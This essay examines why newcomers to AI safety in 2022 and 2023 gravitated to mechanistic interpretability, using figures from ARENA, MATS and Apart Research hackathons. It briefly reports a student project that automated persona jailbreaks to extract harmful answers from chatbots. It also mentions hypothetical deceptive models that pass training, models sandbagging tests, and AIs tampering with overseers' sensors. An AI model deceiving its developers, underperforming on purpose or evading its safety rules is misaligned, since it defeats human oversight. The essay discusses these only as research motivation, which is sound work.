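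Interpretability had a clearer advantage in its exercises. A student who found the wrong induction head could check a worked solution, and one who copied the notebook could see the expected graph. TransformerLens offers the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* with the advice "Steal liberally from this!" In 2023, ARENA's reinforcement learning exercises were less developed, and the program had no exercises on evaluations yet. A new evaluation has no known answer to check against, and a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester wrote a poor prompt. In theoretical work, a newcomer usually needs an experienced researcher to judge whether a new idea is any good.

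Interpretability was easy to start, but not necessarily easier to learn. At the ARENA run of January 2026, participants estimated that they would have needed 3.2 weeks to learn the interpretability material alone and 3.0 weeks for reinforcement learning. ARENA calls interpretability arguably the most technically demanding part of its course. The participants' estimates are guesses from a later group working with more material, but they suggest that the subject's advantage was more in how soon students got a result than in how quickly they mastered it.

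After the exercises, a beginner needs a project. Nanda supplied plenty in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that he began in late 2022 and wrote mainly for people new to the field. He gave each problem a rating:

| Rating | Nanda's description | His rough estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for beginners | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation |
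| B | Approachable for beginners but substantial | At least several weeks |
| C | Harder or less clearly defined | Up to an internship of two or three months |
| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea to start from | None given, as the researcher must plan the project first |

Some of the problems followed directly from the exercises. For instance, Nanda suggested looking for backup induction heads, which would compensate for a deleted head, as some heads in the *Mary* and *John* circuit do. Others involved toy models, networks small or simple enough to study in full, such as a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. Jay Bailey then collected the problems in a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, where people could sort them by difficulty and find collaborators.

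Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, shortened the preparation further. Participants would watch a one-hour video on transformers, skim the TransformerLens notebook, copy it and choose a problem. Those who wanted to write little code could use Nanda's website Neuroscope, which shows the texts that most strongly activate a given neuron, and look for what those texts had in common.

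Newcomers to the other subjects had less of this kind of help. Someone who wanted to work on RLHF had to find a question small enough to test without a company's resources. An evaluator first had to decide which harm to test for and which capabilities a model would need to cause it. Theoretical alignment had well-known open problems, but a beginner could expect to solve few of them in two weeks.

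Interpretability experiments can also be quick. Nanda wrote that someone who had learned the basics should be able to run simple experiments on small models within minutes. When Redwood Research advertised REMIX, it pointed out that a researcher can rerun a model exactly, change one feature of the input and keep everything else fixed, which few other experimental sciences allow. In RLHF, testing a change to the reward means training the model again, which can take hours, and the outcome may vary between runs. A set of evaluation questions can give results as quickly as a patching experiment, but a realistic test of an agent takes much longer to build. In theoretical work, a researcher may spend weeks on an idea before finding a flaw in it.

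Nanda concluded in the hackathon guide that the bar for entry could be much lower in interpretability than in other areas of alignment, though "still far from zero". He was hardly neutral, having written the library, the guides and the list of problems, and he described his own enthusiasm for the field as extremely biased. But the comparison above mostly supports him. Other kinds of safety work were less demanding in one respect or another, while interpretability was unusual in combining modest hardware, exercises with answers, a supply of small projects and quick experiments. The comparison does not show how much these features influenced newcomers' decisions.

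### From an exercise to research

In the introduction to his list, Nanda wrote that the bar for starting interpretability research wasn't that high, but that doing good research was difficult, especially without a mentor. He recommended that people count a first project as a success if they learned a lot, even if the project itself failed. In his late-2022 guide, he told beginners to choose a problem that seemed really easy, because they usually misjudge how hard a problem is.

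In an exercise, somebody else has already done the hard work of choosing a behaviour that the model performs well, prompts of equal length and a suitable measure. More importantly, the student can be confident that there is something to find, while a researcher who picks a new behaviour cannot. Redwood's early attempts to explain how GPT-2 Small chooses between *is* and *was* pointed to a huge number of small effects rather than a tidy circuit. Shlegeris suspected that this was more typical of language models than the *Bob* and *Alice* result. He called work on unusually clear cases "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

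Nanda has been somewhat more hopeful. After his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Adam Gleave asked him whether people could reason about fully explained models, since even the *Mary* and *John* circuit had turned out to be messy. Nanda answered that neither outcome would greatly surprise him. He expected models to contain a huge number of rules of thumb, so explaining 99.9% of a model's performance would mean including a long tail of oddities. But he thought researchers could often understand the main reasons for a behaviour without explaining all of it.

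In the same talk he described a project that needed little computing power but difficult reasoning. He had studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Its internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves, and he found that only six frequencies mattered. The network treated each number as an angle and added two numbers by combining their rotations around a circle, so the total returned to zero after 112.

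He had several kinds of evidence for this. He could read some steps directly from the weights, and the explanation correctly predicted the mathematical form of the neurons. Removing the components that were important in his explanation made performance collapse, while removing everything else improved it slightly. A student could train a similar network cheaply, but recognising trigonometry in its activations and testing the idea in so many ways takes much more skill than running a notebook.

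Without that skill, beginners who run quick experiments can make mistakes faster. Nanda said that the most common error among junior researchers was to invent an elaborate explanation for a behaviour that had a simple one. He also warned hackathon participants that they could easily find something striking in a toy model that had no bearing on real ones. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), which a student wrote after talking to several Yale professors, similarly describes the field as accessible but full of wrong conclusions and impressive-looking tests.

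### Tools and models in 2026

GPT-2 Small is still a standard model for learning the methods. In one arena-in-12-weeks exercise, students carry out a single activation patch on it using the *Mary* and *John* task, work that fits on a Colab T4 according to arena-in-12-weeks. In the September 2025 edition of his guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda says that beginners should be able to code the core techniques on a model of this kind. For projects, he recommends Qwen3 as the default model family because it comes in many sizes and can either answer directly or reason at length first. He considers Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent non-reasoning alternatives.

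The list of essential techniques has changed since 2022. It still includes activation patching, probes, and collecting the texts that most activate part of a model. The main addition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Training one can take a lot of compute, but beginners can use ones that researchers have already trained and released, and can browse the features on a website called Neuronpedia.

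One of Nanda's newer exercises shows how little code a first experiment can take. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs them through GPT-2 Small. The student subtracts the average activation for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones and adds this difference, called a steering vector, to GPT-2 Small's activations while it generates text. Another language model rates whether the text sounds happier.

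TransformerLens now has several alternatives. Orchestra Research's *transformer-lens*, a guide to the library, recommends nnsight for models that aren't transformers or for very large ones that run on someone else's machines, and SAELens for training and analysing sparse autoencoders. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024) repeats the first exercise on a model more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 Small. The exercise needs some adjustments for larger models. A version for a smaller Gemma model warns that the model tends to handle completely random tokens poorly because they are very unlike the natural text it was trained on.

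Nanda stopped recommending his list of 200 problems in July 2024. He called it fairly out of date, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey by more than twenty researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers smaller problems, modeled on ARENA's old monthly challenges. Each puzzle supplies a small trained network and a starter notebook, and the solver has to work out the network's algorithm. One network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

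Nanda now gives beginners at most a month to learn the basics. He then wants them to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, using language models throughout to explain papers and help with code. This help makes it easier to write the code that TransformerLens once spared people from writing, but someone building an evaluation or a training run can use it just as easily. Current advice also gives the old techniques a smaller role. *The Field at a Glance*, which draws heavily on Nanda's writing, recommends the simplest method that works. A researcher should first try prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, then try steering vectors and probes, and study the model's internal mechanisms in detail only if those fail.

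## How many newcomers chose interpretability in 2022 and 2023?

Nobody counted the people who entered technical AI safety in these two years, so any estimate has to come from the programmes they passed through. Much of the evidence comes from one teacher at the ML4Good bootcamps, who argued in August 2023 that interpretability was a poor way to reduce the risks from AI. The teacher thought too many junior researchers were going into it and gave four examples: the final projects at ARENA, the interests of ML4Good students, attendance at Apart Research's hackathons, and competition for places at MATS, a mentoring programme formerly called SERI MATS. Because the teacher picked these examples to show that newcomers were concentrated in interpretability, they are worth comparing with what the programmes published.

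### The projects at ARENA

According to the teacher, 14 of the 16 capstone projects (88%) at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability. This is the most precise figure anyone has given for a bootcamp in this period.

ARENA's report is consistent with the count but isn't enough to confirm it, because it describes only four of the projects, which ARENA picked as particularly impressive. In three of them, students studied a model's internals. One group investigated how a maze-solving network had learned a goal that differed from the intended one. Another traced how a language model stores and gathers information across a long prompt. A third searched the activations of GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, for directions that track whether a statement is true. The fourth group, which didn't need to study internals, automated a way of talking chatbots into playing characters who ignore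 their safety rules, and got harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B.

The teacher did not explain how borderline projects were classed. The search for truth directions, for example, counts as interpretability in the broad sense that ARENA's course uses, but probably not under Bereska and Gavves's stricter definition. The majority doesn't depend on such cases, because six of the 14 projects would have to fail the stricter definition before the share dropped to half.

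A more serious limitation is that the group included only 16 projects. Even if they had been a random sample from all bootcamps, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 64% to 97%. The share of students who chose interpretability could also differ from the share of projects, because some projects may have had several members.

Some of the 14 may have chosen interpretability for their capstones because its experiments can be quick enough to finish in six days, and meant to work on something else afterwards.

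Students spent eleven days on reinforcement learning and training at scale between the interpretability chapter and their projects, which makes it less likely that they chose interpretability because it was fresh in their minds. (At least one participant missed both later chapters because of commitments at MATS.) Advice may have mattered more, since most participants discussed their capstones one to one with Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who also mentored the maze project.

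### What the ARENA students did next

In the months after the course, ARENA wrote that nearly half of the participants were still working on some form of their capstone project, so for them it was evidently more than a convenient way to fill the last week.

ARENA reported one hire, to OpenAI's "DC Evals" team, which evaluated dangerous capabilities rather than working on interpretability. Another participant reached the final interview round for a research engineering post at DeepMind. Several joined a summer research fellowship in Cambridge, and others went back to their degrees or applied for grants. In the exit survey, one of the most common changes of plan was a greater interest in governance, which surprised ARENA because it had meant to produce technical researchers.

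Money also affected what people did. One participant commented under ARENA's report that there was "a good chance" they would take a job in AI capabilities the following year. They preferred alignment work and were applying for it, but had spent several months with partial or no funding. So even someone who sincerely chose interpretability in June 2023 might have left it by the next summer.

ARENA planned to contact everyone after about six months. Its early results don't show how many stayed in interpretability, but it did have about a year of evidence on the five full-time students from its first run. Their activities included building a community around open-source interpretability tools, an interpretability job at EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), internships at CHAI (a research centre in Berkeley), work with the researcher Owain Evans, and independent research on eliciting knowledge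 stored in models. This list looks considerably more varied than 14 out of 16, but it doesn't give a percentage because some of the five had done more than one of these things.

### Interest at ML4Good and the hackathons

The evidence from ML4Good is weaker. The teacher wrote that at each of the last three bootcamps the students had all started out interested in interpretability, but did not say how many students there were or how they had expressed that interest. The teacher also had enough interpretability material for ten hours of classes and admitted steering too many people towards the subject, so it is hard to separate the students' preferences from the teacher's.

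For the hackathons there is at least a number. Esben Kran of Apart Research supplied a figure of 3.12, the ratio of participants at the interpretability hackathons to participants at Apart's other technical ones. It leaves out a governance hackathon. The published results of individual events allow a rough check:

| Event | Subject | Sign-ups | People who submitted | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
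| Autumn 2022 | Behaviour of language models | 29 | 15 | 7 |
| November 2022 | Interpretability | 147 | about 70 | 25 |
| December 2022 | Testing AI systems | 63 | 34 | 11 |
| January 2023 | Interpretability | not given | not given | 15 |

The two events on other subjects had an average of 24.5 people submitting work. The November event had about 70, 2.9 times as many, which is close to Kran's ratio. But the smallest event had only one in-person site, while the November and December events each had five. Those two also offered the same prize money, $2,200, so comparing them is fairer, and November had about twice as many people submitting work. The second interpretability event, in January, drew 15 projects, only four more than the testing event, according to Alignment Jam (2023), the page where participants entered their work. Interpretability was more popular, but probably by a smaller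 factor than 3.12 when other conditions were similar.

Attendance is also a poor guide to whether someone will work on interpretability. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* reports the organisers' survey of participants after the November event. The 28 people who replied put their average chance of working on interpretability at only 60%, up from 52.5%, even though they had just spent a weekend on it and were probably among the keener participants.

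Counting newcomers by the topic of the event they attended also misses some interest in interpretability. The December hackathon was about testing, but two of the winning projects that Apart Research described were closely related to interpretability. One used a method that extracts a model's latent knowledge from its activations. The other tracked a model's loss on different kinds of token during training, so that researchers would know where to apply interpretability tools.

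### What MATS scholars worked on

MATS is a useful comparison because it took more people than ARENA and supported them for months. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 461 people applied for the programme that began in June 2023 and 60 reached the research phase. About a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, while only a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability.

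The MATS figure is the strongest evidence against the idea that nearly everyone was going into interpretability. The MATS scholars began their research within two weeks of the end of ARENA 2.0, but the share working on interpretability was less than a quarter of the share the teacher had counted at ARENA. Some of the gap arises because MATS's *summer 2023* page lists activation engineering, which includes work with steering vectors, separately from mechanistic interpretability. ARENA's students would have met such work as part of interpretability. Including it would raise the MATS share above a fifth, by an unknown amount.

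The next cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, was very different, with 52% of presentations featuring interpretability, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. MATS responded by planning to move its portfolio away from "such a large interpretability dominance". This wording suggests that the programme's organisers thought the concentration was real.

However, the 20% and 52% figures aren't directly comparable, because a presentation may feature interpretability without being mainly about it. For example, one group from the winter cohort used an understanding of a small transformer's internals to prove a minimum level of accuracy for it. MATS lists the resulting paper alongside work on whether models can deliberately underperform in tests and whether they favour their own writing. The mentors had also changed, with 16 new ones in the winter.

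MATS scholars do not choose their research topics freely, so a different set of mentors would have produced a different share working on interpretability, even with the same applicants. MATS selects the mentors and decides how many scholars each can take. In the summer cohort, only about a quarter of scholars said they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter picked from a list or received a project, and the rest were somewhere in between. In the winter, Nanda took 30 people into his training phase, and the ten who went on to the research phase made up about a sixth of the 63 scholars.

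Applications would be better evidence of what newcomers wanted, and the teacher claimed that interpretability streams were among the most competitive. That may well be right, but MATS's published acceptance rates are not enough to confirm it. Mentors accepted between 0% and 31% of their applicants in the summer and between 2.6% and 33% in the winter, but Rocket and colleagues do not say which mentor had which rate. A low rate can also mean that a mentor had few places or very high standards. The mentor who accepted nobody in the summer had received no applications that met their standards, which does not suggest that the stream was popular.

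### Comparison with established researchers

If half of all safety researchers already worked on interpretability, it would not be odd for half of the newcomers to do the same. The teacher was less confident that interpretability was overrepresented among senior people. Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly moved away from it, but Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Apollo Research had active teams.

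Estimates for the whole field are rough. Rocket and colleagues put it at about 500 technical researchers in the winter of 2023–24. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, a unit in which two half-time researchers count as one, and a growth rate of 21% a year. Working backwards at that rate gives about 410 for 2023:

600 / 1.21² ≈ 410

Neither source gives a number for interpretability in 2023. The growth analysis ranks it among the three largest areas in 2025, along with safety work on language models and a miscellaneous category for research that spans several subjects. The miscellaneous category probably includes some interpretability researchers, since organisations with mixed portfolios may be counted there.

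The most specific estimate is on the *Reverse engineering* page of Shallow Review, an online survey of safety research. The page lists 100 to 200 full-time equivalents for work that breaks a model into components, describes what each one computes and tests its causal effects. That is 17% to 33% of a field of 600.

The two sources in this calculation may not have counted the same people. Shallow Review names several university researchers whom a count of AI safety organisations could easily miss, which would make the percentage too high. But its definition is close to the strict one and would leave out much work on probes, which would make the percentage too low. The errors would have to be large to change the comparison with ARENA. About 525 of the 600 would have had to work on interpretability for its share of the field to match its share of ARENA's projects.

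ARENA's students were therefore much more concentrated in interpretability than established researchers, at least in their first projects. The share among MATS scholars in summer 2023, a fifth, was within the field's range. The winter cohort's share was probably above that range, although "featured interpretability" is a looser criterion than Shallow Review's. These comparisons use figures for the field from two years later, when it would have included some of the 2023 newcomers. If they stayed in interpretability, they raised the field's share and made the gap look smaller than it was.

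### Did most newcomers choose it?

If each project or presentation stands for one person, about 59 of the 139 people in the three cohorts (42%) chose interpretability: 14 of 16 at ARENA, about 12 of 60 in the summer MATS cohort and about 33 of 63 in the winter one. This figure is crude because the definitions differ and some people may have attended both programmes. It also leaves out everyone who entered the field through a doctorate, a job or independent study.

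The evidence indicates that interpretability was one of the most common choices among newcomers in 2022 and 2023, and that it probably attracted more interest than any other single subject. ARENA described the field as very popular with new researchers, and most of the final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability. We think it is too strong to say that most newcomers chose it over the two years as a whole, and for 2022 there is little evidence besides hackathon attendance.

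## Did ease of entry draw them, or a judgment that the work mattered?

Neel Nanda wrote much of the material that beginners in mechanistic interpretability learn from, and by July 2025 he had supervised about 50 junior researchers. That month he told 80,000 Hours that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently across AI safety should expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". In a published summary of the interview, Wiblin wrote that interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research. He attributed its popularity to its being fascinating, having better teaching material and needing less computing power.

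When Wiblin asked why enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability had run ahead of its results, Nanda called the field "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so absorbing that certain people can't leave it alone. He added that people could start working on it without much computing power. Days later, in another part of the conversation, he gave careers advice and said the field had better educational resources than newer areas such as AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is untrustworthy.

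Two of these reasons concern ease, but Nanda described the fascination as the fundamental problem. He didn't estimate how much each reason mattered. He also didn't think people were wrong to value the work, since he wanted more talented researchers in every area of AI safety, including his own.

### The case for ease

A newcomer often has a few weeks, little money and nobody to check their reasoning. Interpretability suited these constraints unusually well, so a person could choose it through sensible steps without asking whether it would make AI safer. Someone who knows linear algebra looks for a way to use it, finds interpretability exercises, gets a result in the first week and picks a project from Nanda's list. By the time they apply to a research programme, an interpretability project may be the only work they have to show.

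The ML4Good teacher who criticised the concentration in 2023 remembered having a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondering how to reuse it, and going into interpretability without asking many questions. The account is candid, but the teacher was reconstructing an old motive while arguing that the choice had been a mistake, and may have remembered giving it less thought than they really did.

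Nanda similarly told 80,000 Hours that people could easily learn about interpretability alone, conclude that it was amazing and never consider another area. He also said they tended to notice only the areas that others talked about. If he is right, many newcomers never compared their options, even if they sincerely believed in the one they chose.

Ease of entry can also attract people who don't plan to stay in interpretability. Nanda suggested that someone struggling to enter any part of AI safety might benefit from learning some interpretability, since they could do it outside an established team and would gain technical skills. Some people do move on, such as Cody Rushing, who worked with Nanda at MATS and later joined Redwood Research to work full-time on AI control.

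Mechanistic interpretability was easy to enter partly because Redwood and Nanda thought the research was important and so wrote material on it. Students could have benefited from that judgment without sharing it.

### The case for importance

A newcomer in 2022 could also find a serious argument for choosing interpretability. When Redwood Research advertised REMIX that October, it asked readers to imagine two AI systems that give identical, equally helpful outputs on every training example. One is helpful for the right reasons, while the other is deceiving its developers. Nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour in training, but mature interpretability techniques might distinguish them if they revealed how each system arrived at its answers.

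Someone who accepted this argument and worried mainly about deception had a good reason to choose interpretability even if it was hard. There was also plenty to do. Redwood wrote that researchers had explained almost no interesting behaviours of machine learning models, even those that were tiny by the standards of the time.

The alternatives to interpretability could look weak. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes interpretability as probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. It is sceptical of Paul Christiano's mathematical approach because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuitions. It welcomes the evaluation work at Christiano's organisation but classes it as governance, which could buy time but would not directly solve the technical problem. A reader who agreed with this and wanted to do technical work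 would have had few other options.

One researcher made much the same point in reply to the ML4Good teacher, saying that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they didn't see equally promising alternatives. The researcher thought the best way to change this would be to write clear arguments for other directions. The teacher answered that the original critique had included plenty of alternatives, such as attacking models to find their weaknesses, monitoring their written reasoning, and technical work to support regulation. The researcher replied that the teacher had listed these options but hadn't really argued that they were valuable.

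They also disagreed about how to judge a young science. The teacher wanted to start from the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and ask which research would prevent each one. The researcher thought this was the wrong approach, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding it. The researcher preferred to look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from experiments, and thought interpretability had both. On this view, some of what attracts beginners to the subject is also evidence that it's a good scientific bet. Even so, the researcher conceded that the teacher's figures suggested junior people were probably overweighting it.

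The most prominent argument from inside an AI company came later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, which has worked on interpretability since its founding. He argued that many risks from AI would be much easier to address if people could see how models work. Developers can test a model for deception by talking to it, but a deceptive model's answers aren't reliable evidence. Developers also find ways around a model's safety rules only by trial and error, and might be able to block them systematically if they could see its internals. Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he wanted more people to start working on interpretability immediately.

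Amodei's essay appeared too late to influence anyone who entered in 2022 or 2023, but it shows how hard it can be to separate the motives. He told academics and independent researchers that the field was a natural fit for them, partly because they could study much of it without huge computing resources, and he mentioned that Anthropic was hiring. A reader who then joined the field could have done so because the work seemed urgent, because they had enough computing power to do it, or because there was a job.

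A student can believe that interpretability matters without having compared it with anything else. They may have thought through the deception argument, or they may trust that a respected research direction is respected for good reasons. Deferring to experts is often sensible for a beginner. But if many newcomers did so, their choice would add little evidence of the field's merits beyond the experts' own opinion.

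### Appeal, teachers and jobs

Nanda put most emphasis on a third reason, besides ease and importance. He said that he and many others were attracted by the "romantic vision" of bringing clarity to alien brains that were reshaping the world. A researcher quoted in Redwood Research's call for REMIX participants similarly compared the work to having an alien species on a dissection table. The researcher described a cycle of noticing something odd, guessing what it does, devising a test and finding the guess partly wrong, and said it was fun to build a case that would persuade a sceptic.

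Wiblin asked why people couldn't get equally excited about AI control, or about supervising AI on work humans can't easily check. Nanda answered that most AI safety researchers were bad at marketing. He said they could present control as a contest of wits with a potentially superhuman schemer but mostly hadn't, while several interpretability researchers were good at presenting their results. Some of interpretability's appeal may therefore come from presentation, which other areas could improve without writing exercises.

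Nanda told 80,000 Hours that many people doing interpretability, possibly including himself, wouldn't otherwise be doing safety work. Better exercises on evaluations would do little to move someone into that field if they took up interpretability because they enjoyed the puzzle and learned about the risks afterwards.

Teachers could also have influenced the choice. At Redwood the same people did interpretability research and taught it, and at ARENA in 2023 an interpretability researcher advised most of the students on their final projects. Students naturally ask their teachers what to work on. A teacher who knows one field well can suggest a suitable problem in it, predict where the student will get stuck and recommend someone to contact.

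Teachers may teach interpretability without thinking it is the most important subject. The ML4Good teacher taught it because it was a highly engaging introduction to AI research, but believed most of the junior people it attracted would be better off working on something else. MLAB's designers had similarly valued it as a way to understand models. Students who spend days on a subject may reasonably assume that their teachers are recommending it as a career.

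Newcomers also need somewhere to go next. Redwood said it might hire people who did well at REMIX, and by 2025 Nanda could name interpretability teams at three large AI companies, several university groups and a startup, Goodfire, that had raised $50 million before it had a product. A student who wanted any job in AI safety could have chosen interpretability because of the openings. In late 2024, a physics doctoral student looking for a way into alignment wrote that their only lead was to find something interesting at MATS and apply. The available mentors largely determine which research area someone in that position chooses.

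Jobs and mentors probably can't explain most of the early interest. The ML4Good teacher thought interpretability was among the most competitive choices at MATS and that rejected applicants lost motivation. If so, applicants outnumbered places, and someone who cared only about getting a place would have done better to apply elsewhere. Nanda similarly said in 2025 that a field can add teams and mentors only so fast, however many people want to join.

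### The streetlight argument

In an October 2022 call for participants, Buck Shlegeris compared Redwood's study of easily explained behaviours to the joke about searching under a streetlight, but wrote that this kind of work still looked pretty good to him. It tackled a part of the problem that he strongly suspected people could solve, and each new example had so far taught him something. He thought the benefit might start to decline after about ten more projects.

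His warning was about choosing a problem within interpretability. Someone who enters the field because it's easy to enter can spend years on one of its hardest questions, while someone who enters because it's important can begin with something simple, such as induction heads, to learn the methods. We therefore can't infer why researchers were studying GPT-2 Small from evidence that they picked convenient behaviours in it.

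*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published by Stanford University, similarly defends the field while criticising some of its choices. It recommends analysing problems that matter, instead of only demonstrating a method on toy problems and hoping someone else finds an important use for it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth later applied the joke to alignment as a whole in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He argued that most people in AI safety worked on easy problems rather than on those most likely to determine humanity's survival. He proposed two ways this happens and illustrated each with an imaginary newcomer.

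In his first example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why it is so hard, realises that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep funding him. The field can fill up with people like Bob even if neither of them prefers easy work, because people who try hard problems leave and funders can measure Bob's output much more easily than its effect on humanity's survival.

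Carol, in the other example, is also interested in latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensor readings. She sees no way to begin, flinches and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, perhaps that a simplified version will still be useful. Wentworth thought that if someone argued her out of one justification, she would just find another.

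If people like Alice kept leaving, the field would become concentrated in interpretability over months or years, as newcomers tried various subjects and some of them failed. Flinching can happen within seconds, so it could affect someone's first choice. At ARENA in 2023, interpretability already dominated the projects students did at the end of a six-week course, when few could have spent months failing at something else. Departures like Alice's can hardly explain that, although they may help explain who remained in the field later.

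Wentworth's argument has serious limits as an account of motives. He assumed that most researchers were working on the wrong problems and linked to other essays for the argument. He acknowledged that he was speculating about people's thoughts and that they would find his speculation unfair. He also noted that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

The researcher Leo Gao objected that most work in any field is bad and that a few people make progress anyway. He compared alignment with the early days of language models, when critics dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching and some of the papers that later proved most important got little attention. At the time, it was hard to tell whether GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence or an amusing dead end. Gao thought interpretability was in a similar position.

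Wentworth largely agreed with him about interpretability. He thought most of the work was poor, often in the way his own essay described, but that interpretability rewarded the wrong things less than other areas did. He said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if humanity had about ten times as long as he expected. So Wentworth's essay, which is often harsh about the rest of alignment research, is weaker support than it first appears for the claim that newcomers chose interpretability to avoid difficult work.

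Readers were still arguing about the essay when LessWrong reviewed the best posts of 2024. One reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was people correctly prioritising by tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of effort is likely to bring. Another found his account of flinching insightful but thought people could do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity, without always aiming directly at the central problem. If the second reviewer is right, choosing a subject because it is fascinating needn't be a mistake.

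### When an easier subject is the better choice

A simple calculation shows why someone who cares only about reducing risk might still choose the easier subject. Suppose a newcomer has a year to spend, and multiplies the value of a useful advance in each area by the chance of making one:

expected value = value of an advance × chance of making it

With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

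| Area | Value of an advance | Newcomer's chance in a year | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical alignment | 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 15% | 0.30 |

In this case, an advance in interpretability would be the least valuable of the three, but interpretability is still the best choice because the newcomer is much more likely to achieve something there. The newcomer chose it both because it was tractable and because they wanted to reduce risk, so asking which was the real reason would be a mistake.

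Crowding can reverse the answer. If other people would have made two thirds of the newcomer's discoveries anyway, the expected value of interpretability falls to 0.10, below that of evaluations. For this reason, Nanda advised people who were indifferent between areas to choose a more neglected one. But he also warned against treating researchers as interchangeable. He found interpretability problems beautiful and needed quick results to stay motivated, so he expected to be much less effective elsewhere. In the table, someone like him might have a 15% chance in interpretability and only 2% in evaluations.

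Suppose a course adds excellent exercises on evaluations that raise the newcomer's chance of a useful advance there from 5% to 15%. The expected value rises to 0.45, and the newcomer should switch, even though their view of which problems matter hasn't changed. New exercises can therefore redirect people who care about importance as well as people who care about convenience, so the contrast between these motives is less sharp than it first seems.

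However, the calculation depends on the chance of a *useful* advance, and exercises may improve only the chance of getting some result. Bob had results to show after a few months, but Wentworth thought he had made no progress on any problem likely to matter. A student who finds an induction head on the first afternoon could easily take it as a sign that they have a good chance of explaining deception in a large model, but it is weak evidence of anything beyond the exercise working.

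### What newcomers have said about their reasons

Testimony from leaders is weak evidence about why students chose interpretability. Nanda has met many newcomers, but mostly people who had already applied to work with him or asked him about the field. He rarely meets those who tried the exercises and left, or who chose something else from the start. When Wiblin asked whether people of 19 or 20 differ much in which areas suit them, Nanda said he had no data from randomised trials and was relying on intuition.

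The others had reasons to favour one account. Redwood, in its call for applicants, and Amodei, in his essay, were trying to attract people, so they emphasised the importance of the work. The ML4Good teacher, who wanted fewer people to join, described the choice as thoughtless, while the researcher who answered the teacher thought interpretability was a good bet and described the choice as considered. Their explanations match their opinions of the field so closely that they may reflect those opinions more than the students' reasons.

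Better evidence would come from newcomers themselves, but there is little of it. The published results of ARENA's and Apart Research's 2022 and 2023 surveys mostly cover participants' plans and their ratings of the events. They don't show how many chose interpretability because of the exercises and how many because of the deception argument.

A few people have described their own decisions. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when he started, he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable, which he found depressing. Then he came across Chris Olah's work, which had identified individual neurons in image models that responded to curves or to pictures of Donald Trump. He thought it might be possible for researchers to understand these systems completely. The attempt might well fail, he thought, but success was likely enough to make it important. He describes both fascination and a judgment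 about impact. He doesn't mention exercises, which is unsurprising because many of them didn't exist until he wrote them later.

Some people did weigh the arguments. One reader who was considering more interpretability work read the ML4Good teacher's critique to see whether it would dissuade them, and it mostly didn't. The reader agreed that existing results were unimpressive but thought people could do better work. They also had in mind a use that the teacher had barely criticised, which was finding the part of a model that represents its goal and changing it. However, this person sounded more like an experienced researcher than a newcomer, and a beginner would have found it harder to judge the critique's technical claims. After a talk on AI risks and a presentation on interpretability, at least one person in a teacher's audience asked what the point of interpretability was.

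These accounts are too few to estimate how common each motive was, and people who write publicly about their careers aren't typical. Even in a large survey, applicants to safety programmes may mention the importance of the work more readily than free hardware, because they know organisers want to hear how it will reduce risk. People also tend to find good reasons for a choice after making it, so a student who started in June because the exercises were convenient could sincerely believe by August that interpretability is important.

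### What each explanation predicts

Since people's stated reasons are so unreliable, a better test is to see what they do when circumstances change. The explanations make different predictions about the share of newcomers who choose interpretability:

| Main reason for choosing it | Other subjects gain equally good exercises | Experts' opinion of interpretability falls | Teachers from other fields take over |
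|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | Large fall | Little change | Little change if the exercises stay the same |
| Importance | Fall only if the exercises make other valued work more tractable | Large fall once newcomers hear the arguments | Little change unless the teachers change students' minds |
| Intellectual appeal | Small fall, unless the new subjects are as absorbing | Little change | Little change |
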